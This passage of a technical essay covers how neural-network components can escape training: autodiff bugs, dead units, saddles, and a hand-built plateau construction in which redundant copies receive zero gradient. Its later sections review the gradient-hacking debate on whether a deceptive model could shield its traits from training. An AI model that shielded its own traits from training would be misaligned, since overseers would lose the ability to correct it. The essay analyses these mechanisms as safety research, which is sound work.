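| TensorFlow | 29 | 23 | 18 | 2 |
| JAX | 34 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| OneFlow | 30 | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 173 | 144 | 107 | 38 |

The last column counts all fixed bugs, not only those in autodiff, and the autodiff bugs include crashes as well as wrong values.

Some of the PyTorch bugs show how much the location of an error matters. The function hardshrink sets small inputs to zero. With a threshold of 0 it is the identity, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but autodiff returned 0 at the single input 0. The function trace adds up a matrix's diagonal. A 4 × 2 matrix has only two diagonal entries, but reverse mode gave three entries a derivative of 1. This error occurs for every 4 × 2 matrix, but it passes back too much gradient.

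The bug in rrelu, a version of ReLU with a random slope for negative inputs, is the kind that could shield a component from training. Autodiff returned a derivative of 0 instead of 1 at the inputs 0.125 and 0.4313, which are positive and not near the kink. The test used slopes between −2.9 and −2.7, but PyTorch's default slopes are positive, which may explain why nobody had noticed the bug. PyTorch's developers gave it high priority and fixed it immediately.

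Later searches have found few wrong gradients, but most of those searches targeted other things. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used language models to turn 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports into tests for similar functions. In PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7, they found 31 silent bugs, which cause no crash or error message. Only one was a wrong gradient, in the activation function hardswish. Of the 31 bugs, 23 had survived for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30.

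Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, compared the same operations across seven libraries. They found 72 discrepancies, of which developers had confirmed 25 and fixed 23. Because they compared outputs, their tests would miss a faulty derivative rule, which leaves the output correct.

### Could a bug shield a component?

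A library bug would shield a component more reliably than a kink reached through rounding, because the software returns the same wrong zero every time and small changes elsewhere in the network do not move the component out of the affected region. But the bug must lie on every path from the component to the loss, because a skip connection around it would still carry a gradient. The affected region must also include the values that occur on all the training examples. If the bug affected a common operation, most of the network would stop learning and someone would notice, so the most likely places for such a bug are rare functions, unusual settings and new hardware.

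One documented bug froze a working part of a network, though not through a wrong derivative. In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, Simon (2025) describes training a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and reconstructs it, on a MacBook. The loss stopped falling too early. The decoder's weights changed, but the encoder's stayed exactly at their starting values, even though the encoder affected every output and received large gradients.

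The cause was a fault in PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs. Simon had initialized the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, which left the encoder's weights in an unusual order in memory. Two operations that Adam uses could not write to memory in that order, so they put their results in a temporary buffer, and the results never reached the weights. Plain SGD worked, and so did Adam on the CPU. PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations.

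This encoder meets the definition of a shielded component. As with updates lost to rounding, the gradients alone did not show the fault, but comparing the weights before and after an optimizer step would have shown it immediately.

A finite-difference check can detect wrong derivatives in whole components as well as in single functions. The check measures the loss at w + εd and w − εd, where w is the component's weights and d is a random direction, and compares the resulting slope with the dot product of d and the computed gradient. This takes two forward passes, however many weights the component has. If the computed gradient is zero but the measured slope is not, the gradient is wrong. A stop-gradient also fails this check. A staircase passes when ε is small, but a larger ε spans several steps and reveals the overall slope.

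The check needs high precision. If the loss is near 1 and ε is 0.001, rounding the two losses to float32 can change the measured slope by about 0.00006, which could hide a small effect. Switching to float64 fixes this but may also make the bug disappear. Apple's GPUs do not support float64, so when Simon switched to it, the computation moved to the CPU and the encoder began to train, which for a while made the bug look like a precision problem.

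Comparing two frameworks on the same weights and batch avoids finite differences. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) ran the same fine-tuning job in PyTorch and in an independent framework, using a language model with 596 million parameters. The losses on held-out data differed by 0.134 per cent on average, and the median gradient lengths agreed to within 0.1 per cent. The comparison exposed 17 faults, including a wrong backward pass for a product with a transposed matrix. Fixing this fault and a misplaced adapter changed the held-out loss by only 0.0003, while correcting the format of the training text changed it by 0.15.

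A shielded component could be easy to miss in such totals. If its gradient should be 4 per cent as long as the whole gradient, losing it shortens the whole by only 0.08 per cent. The frameworks therefore have to be compared one component at a time, which would reveal a gradient that is zero in one and nonzero in the other. Both frameworks may still make the same error, which this comparison would miss. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (2023) warns that some failures come from the usual methods of automatic differentiation and recur across tools. For example, PyTorch and TensorFlow both incorrectly return zero for the derivative of relu(x) − relu(−x) at x = 0.

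## Flat regions, where the correct gradient is zero

A component can also go untrained even if autodiff computes every derivative correctly. This happens when small changes to the component's weights don't change the loss, so the correct gradient is zero. A different convention for ReLU′(0), higher precision or a corrected library would then make no difference.

### Inactive and saturated units

The most common case is a ReLU unit whose input is negative for every training example. Researchers call such a unit dead, or inactive. Its outgoing weights receive no gradient because its output is always 0, and its incoming weights receive none because its slope is also 0.

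Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied how units get into this state in agents that learn Atari games. Each agent's first three layers had fixed random weights and turned each screen into 3,136 numbers, which fed a layer of 64 ReLU units. Each screen is then a point, and each unit has a boundary that separates the points where it is on from the points where it is off. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the points form a tight cluster far from zero. A randomly placed boundary usually misses the cluster, so the unit is either on for every screen or off for every screen.

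Only 3 to 6 of the 64 units stayed alive in Pong. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, which moves the cluster to zero, 59 to 63 stayed alive. The agents then reached a training score of 18 out of 21 within 5 million steps, while none had done so in 50 million steps on the original screens. But the number of live units is a poor guide to how well a network performs. In Breakout, the same subtraction kept more units alive without clearly improving the scores, and an agent from Norton's earlier work reached expert play in Pong with three live units, after much longer training.

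Training can also switch units off. One step of Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, but a unit with 3,136 inputs adds up 3,136 such changes. If every input is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step can shift the unit's total input by about 3.1. Norton considers the evidence for this cause weaker than the evidence for the cluster's position.

A dead unit stays dead in these agents because the layer's inputs are fixed. In an ordinary network, the earlier layers keep changing and can raise a unit's input above zero again. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that units inactive on a whole batch of 8,192 tokens can turn back on. But after some point early in training, the model effectively never uses the units that are still idle.

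A unit can also get stuck at a value other than zero. If the input to a ReLU6 unit exceeds 6 on every example, the unit always outputs 6. Its incoming weights receive no gradient, but its outgoing weights still train because its output is not zero. This unit is a shielded component, although it contributes only a constant. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) advises against the TSine activation function because it has wide regions of zero gradient.

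Smooth functions that level off, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), never become completely flat. At z = 20 the sigmoid's slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in float32 the output rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope as output × (1 − output) gets 0. This 0 is a rounding error, unlike the correct zero slope of ReLU6 in its flat regions.

### Inactive units in trained networks

Inactive units are common in some language models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) searched the OPT models, which use ReLU, for neurons that never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Most newer models use smooth activation functions whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so for these models *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) also counted a neuron as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

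Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, returned to ReLU because software can run faster by skipping the zeros it outputs. They added a mild penalty on activation size and counted a neuron as dead at a training step if it was inactive on all of that step's roughly one million tokens.

In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined gradients as well as activations. They froze two models trained with the Muon optimizer and collected gradients for a thousand steps. They counted a neuron as dead if it would get less than 1 per cent of the average squared update and its activations were below 5 per cent of the layer's median.

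| Source | Model | Neurons examined | Dead | Outputs exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT-66B | some layers | over 70% | yes |
| Singh and Sajjad | OPT-6.7B | first layer | 23% | yes |
| Singh and Sajjad | Phi-2 | first layer | 21.5% | no |
| Singh and Sajjad | Llama-2-7B | first layer | 0.05% | no |
| Cetin and colleagues | own model, 1.5 billion weights | average over layers | over 30% | yes |
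| Dewulf and colleagues | Rnj-1 | all layers | 1.1% | no |
| Dewulf and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | first layer | 28.6% | no |

The rows measure different things. A smooth neuron with small outputs can still receive a gradient, so the figure for Phi-2 doesn't show that a fifth of the layer has stopped training. The test that Cetin and colleagues used can overcount dead neurons, because a neuron that fires on average once per million tokens would be silent in about 37 per cent of million-token steps. Still, the share of dead neurons in their model settled after about a thousand steps, and they describe these neurons as permanently inactive. The model's average score on seven tasks was 46.2 per cent, against 46.4 per cent without the penalty.

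Dewulf and colleagues traced the problem in Muon to a feedback loop. Muon largely evens out the strengths of the different directions in a layer's update, but a neuron with a very small gradient still gets a very small update. The neuron then learns slowly, contributes little and keeps getting small gradients. Scaling every neuron's update to the same length prevented this in their experiments. This scaling can help a smooth neuron whose gradient is tiny, but not a ReLU neuron whose gradient is exactly zero.

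They also found neurons in later layers of Rnj-1 with small updates but large activations. These resemble shielded components more than the dead neurons do, because they may well affect the output. However, it is hard to tell from measurements on a finished model whether training fails to reach such a neuron or the neuron already needs no change.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a language model's activations into simpler features, can lose even more units. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only 12 million of one autoencoder's 34 million units were alive, and up to 90 per cent of units can die without countermeasures. One countermeasure adds a second loss term that gives the dead units a gradient.

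A dead unit has no effect on the output during training, so it is not a shielded component. But it keeps its weights, and it could become active on an input unlike any in the training data.

### Zero times zero

Multiplication can produce a correct zero gradient without a flat region. Suppose a network with weights a and b has output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)². The derivative of ab with respect to a is b, and the derivative with respect to b is a. At a = b = 0 both are zero, so neither weight moves. Raising only one weight would not change the loss, but raising both to 0.1 lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.49. This improvement is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so the gradient does not reflect it.

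This point is a saddle, and a small push is enough for training to leave it. If both weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, they grow by about 10 per cent per step and pass 0.9 after about 80 steps.

A whole network can sit at such a point. *Challenge*, the 2023 post that asked for a gradient hacker or a proof that none exists, sets three conditions for a setting of the weights to count:

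1. Some other setting gives a lower loss.
2. Training from every sufficiently close starting point converges back to it.
3. From each of those starting points, some of the network's activations, averaged over the data, equal the gradient of the loss.

James Payor offered what he called a "troll example", a fully connected network without skip connections whose weights and biases are all zero. With one hidden unit, the network computes

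y = v · relu(ux + b) + c

where u, v, b and c are all 0. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to y. The derivative for v is δ × relu(0) = 0. The derivatives for u and b contain the product v × ReLU′(0), which is 0 because v is 0. The value of ReLU′(0) therefore makes no difference, unlike in the altered unit ReLU(w₁x) + 1, where it decided whether w₁ could move. Only c receives a gradient, so the network learns the best constant output and nothing else.

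Thomas Larsen, one of the two people who posed the challenge, replied that the network fails the second condition for most datasets, because nearby weights won't return to zero. The one-unit network gives two examples of weights that don't return. If u and v start slightly positive and larger inputs should give larger outputs, the weights grow as in the product above. If u and b start slightly negative and all inputs are positive, the unit is dead, so its weights stay where they are.

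*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) showed that weight decay can create bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer. An example is the product of three weights, with the loss ½(abc − 1)² + ½λ(a² + b² + c²). Raising all three weights from 0 to a small ε lowers the first term by about ε³ but raises the second by 1.5λε², which is larger when ε is small enough. With λ = 0.1, gradient descent shrinks the weights back to zero if ε is below about 0.1. With two weights, both changes are proportional to ε², and any λ below 1 is too weak to hold the weights at zero.

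This does not answer the challenge, because the challenge's loss has no decay term. The all-zero network also protects nothing useful, since its output does not depend on its input.

Another commenter, John Wentworth, suggested adding a layer that estimates the gradient but has no connection to the output. This also fails the second condition. If the layer is truly disconnected, nothing returns its weights to their old values after a perturbation. If it is connected through a weight of zero, a perturbation makes that weight nonzero, and training then puts the layer to use.

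### Redundant copies on a plateau

The 2021 proof against redundancy does not exclude a combining function that is flat over only some of the copies' common values. An example is

C(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so small changes to either copy leave the output at 1 and both derivatives are correctly zero. The output would still be 1 if either copy were removed. But when both copies output the same value below 1/2, the sum is below the cap and each copy receives the full gradient. For example, if both output 0.4, C is 0.8.

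A ReLU network can compute this function as 1 − relu(1 − a − b). The ReLU unit comes after the copies and protects them from training on the plateau because it is inactive there.

Copies that always output 1 would contribute only a constant. To carry information about the input they must sometimes output 0, where C is not flat. But a second flat region can block the gradient there. Suppose a feature s is 0 or 1 in every training example, and let

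- a = b = relu(5s − 4)
- y = c − v · relu(d − a − b), where c, v and d start at 1

When s = 1, both copies output 1, the last ReLU is inactive and y is 1. When s = 0, the last ReLU is active and y is 0, but the copies' own ReLUs have an input of −4 and pass no gradient to their weights. The copies thus signal to the rest of the network whether the feature is present, and their weights receive a correct zero gradient on every example.

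Now suppose there is a second feature r, also 0 or 1, and y should be 1 only when s = 1 and r = 0. Giving r a weight of −5 in both copies would fit all the data. But if r's weight starts at 0 in both, its gradient is zero on every example, so training never changes it. Changing the weight in only one copy would not help, because the other copy would still bring the sum to 1.

Training still changes c, v and d. If all four combinations of s and r are equally common, c falls to 1/2, which leaves an average squared error of 1/4 on the examples with s = 1, and v and d settle at about 0.71. The last ReLU stays inactive for s = 1 as long as d is below 2, so the copies remain shielded.

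The copies here are a component that affects the output and that the loss should change, but training never changes it, even though autodiff makes no error. This result depends on the data. At the starting weights, a single training example with s between 0.8 and 0.9 would put both copies between 0 and 1/2 and send them a gradient. The example is also hand-built and does not show that training would produce such an arrangement.

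### The debate over thresholds

The online debate about redundancy concerned Hubinger's more ambitious mechanism, in which a model deliberately fails if training changes one of its traits. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Ngo replied that if failure began at a sharp threshold, training would repeatedly cross it and be pushed back. If failure instead increased gradually as the trait changed, training would settle where the harm from failing balanced the benefit of further change. Either way, the model would keep failing in practice, and training would weaken the mechanism that causes the failures.

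A small calculation illustrates both cases. Let x be the trait, and let the task loss be ½(x − 2)², so training pushes x from 0 towards 2. When x exceeds 1, the model adds a penalty with strength p, a trainable weight that starts at 3. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Penalty when x > 1 | What happens to x | When p becomes too weak to hold x back |
|---|---|---|
| p, a sudden jump | passes 1 and continues towards 2 | never holds it, and p reaches 0 after 30 steps |
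| p(x − 1), a sharp bend | crosses 1 back and forth | after roughly 800 steps |
| ½p(x − 1)², a gradual rise | settles near 1.25, then drifts upwards | after roughly 430 steps |

The jump does not even make x bounce, because its slope is zero on both sides. In all three cases, p falls whenever the penalty is active, because lowering p lowers the loss. Ngo acknowledged that a capable, determined model might make such changes difficult, because many slightly altered versions of it would still try to resist.

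Redundancy could protect part of this mechanism. Suppose two subnetworks each detect x > 1, and a function like min(1, a + b) merges their outputs. While both detect a violation, neither receives a gradient. But p comes after the merge, so it still falls. In the earlier cats-and-dogs example, the defender of redundancy avoided a merging weight by having the two subnetworks corrupt different features. But the ordinary weights that turn whiskers and eyes into a classification would still receive a gradient.

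The sceptic objected that a gradient acts on the subnetworks while their outputs switch. The defender answered that computers store activations with a limited number of bits, so one could design subnetworks that never output anything between 0.01 and 0.99. The sceptic granted that the switch might happen within one training step, but expected that in that case the network would either bounce across the threshold or stay so close to it that intermediate outputs would appear.

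The plateau example supports the defender for checks on data, because a gap in the data is enough to avoid intermediate values. A check on the model's own weights is different, because training moves x through the gap. If the switch takes up an interval of 0.02 and x moves 0.1 per step, x lands inside the interval on about one crossing in five. The slope there is 50, so nonzero gradients are rare but large.

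Participants also disagreed about how two copies would arise. One suggested that both might do general reasoning and be useful until late in training. Another expected the rest of the network to rely on whichever copy was slightly better, leaving the other without a purpose.

Conjecture made the broadest case that gradient descent rules out such structures. Gradient descent updates every weight at once according to that weight's effect on the loss. If a circuit raises the loss, training changes its inputs, internal weights and outputs, along with the parts of the network it influences. Gradient descent also uses only first derivatives at the current point, so a nearby cliff in the loss does not affect the update.

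Conjecture concluded that a component cannot shield itself while it is "differentiably connected" to the loss. The plateau example is a counterexample, because the copies there are differentiably connected to the loss, but the derivative through that connection is zero on every training example. Because gradient descent relies on first derivatives, it also does not move toward a nearby improvement if the loss in between is flat, just as it does not avoid a nearby cliff.

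Conjecture listed exceptions of its own:

- very flat or badly curved regions
- gradient clipping
- examples within a batch whose gradients cancel
- stop-gradients and other operations without a useful derivative

It described all of these except the cancellation as easy for researchers to spot. For flat regions, it recommended optimizers that adjust better to the shape of the loss, and a commenter on Ngo's post suggested occasionally using Newton's method, which relies on second derivatives. Both would help where the gradient is small but not zero. Second derivatives would also reveal the way out of a zero-times-zero saddle, but they wouldn't help on a true plateau, where they are zero too.

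In his reply to Ngo, Hubinger expected a deceptive model to perform almost perfectly, so that the loss would no longer push against the trait. The model would then only have to resist random drift, and a gradual penalty would be enough for that. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, since real tasks are too complex for a perfect score and developers can always set harder ones.

### What else moves the weights

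A zero gradient keeps a weight in place only if nothing else moves it. The commenter who proposed redundancy in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* added the condition "if we ignore regularization", but most large training runs use weight decay, which regularizes by shrinking the weights.

Suppose the two copies merged by min(1, a + b) are single weights that start at 1, and weight decay shrinks each by a fraction 0.0001 per step. They reach 1/2 after (ln 2)/0.0001, or about 6,900, steps. Their sum then falls below 1, and both receive gradients again. By then the copies are no longer redundant, because either one alone would give an output of only 1/2.

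This rate of decay is realistic. Cetin and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.001, which multiply to 0.0001 per step. Because their learning rate rises at first and later falls, the copies would take about 7,500 steps to reach 1/2, a quarter of the 30,000 steps they used to train their 1.5-billion-weight model.

Decay does not always end the protection. The cap in min(1, a + b) is fixed at 1, but a network could compute the cap with a trainable bias d, as in relu(d − a − b). If d decays at the same rate as a and b, the sign of d − a − b never changes. However, many training recipes exempt biases from decay. In the example with s and r, decay would then shrink the weight of 5 in each copy but leave the bias of −4 and d = 1 unchanged. The plateau would end after only about 1,050 steps, when the weight reaches 4.5. Rounding in bfloat16 without master weights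 could cancel the decay entirely.

The same distinction applies to dead ReLU units. A unit with an input weight of −1 and a bias of 0.5 is always inactive if every training input is at least 1. If only the weight decays, the unit turns on for x = 1 once the weight rises above −0.5, again after about 6,900 steps. If the weight and bias decay at the same rate, the unit stays dead while both shrink towards zero. According to *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025), a solution that contains such zero neurons is usually a saddle point of the loss with decay, because small changes to them can reduce the total size of the weights without increasing the error. But the gradient at exactly zero doesn't point towards those changes, so something else has to start them.

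Momentum carries weights some distance into a flat region. With β = 0.9, a weight whose gradient drops to zero travels a further nine times the length of its last step. If that step was 0.01, the weight moves another 0.09. This may take it across a narrow plateau, but on a wide one it soon stops.

New data can end the protection at once, because a region that is flat for the old examples may not be flat for new ones. Fine-tuning a model on different data may therefore start to train weights that had long stayed fixed. It is uncertain how often this happens, but in Rnj-1, 99.8 per cent of the dead neurons that Dewulf and colleagues found on ordinary web text were also dead on three other datasets, which included code and mathematics.

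Noise is the last force that could move a dead unit's weights. The noise in SGD comes from differences between examples' gradients, and for a dead unit these gradients are all zero. Only noise from another source can move the weights, and it may take a long time. If two copies start at 1 and each changes randomly by about 0.001 per step, their sum typically takes on the order of 500,000 steps to fall from 2 to 1.

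Noise can even leave more neurons dead. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) analysed training in continuous time with random noise added to every weight. In their simulations of a ReLU network with three hidden layers and no regularization, neurons became more likely to be dead as time passed, until almost every network output only zeros. They call this neural heat death. A working network must keep its weights within a limited region to keep its loss low, but where the whole network is dead the loss is flat, so noise can carry the weights ever further in many directions. Regularization stops this spread, and the probability of a dead network then settles at a level that approaches 1 only as the regularization weakens.

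Noise works better when it targets dead neurons and shrinks their weights. After every training step, Cetin and colleagues replaced the incoming gate weights of each dead neuron with 90 per cent of their old values plus 10 per cent of new random ones. This almost eliminated dead neurons, and the model's average task score rose from 46.2 to 46.6 per cent.
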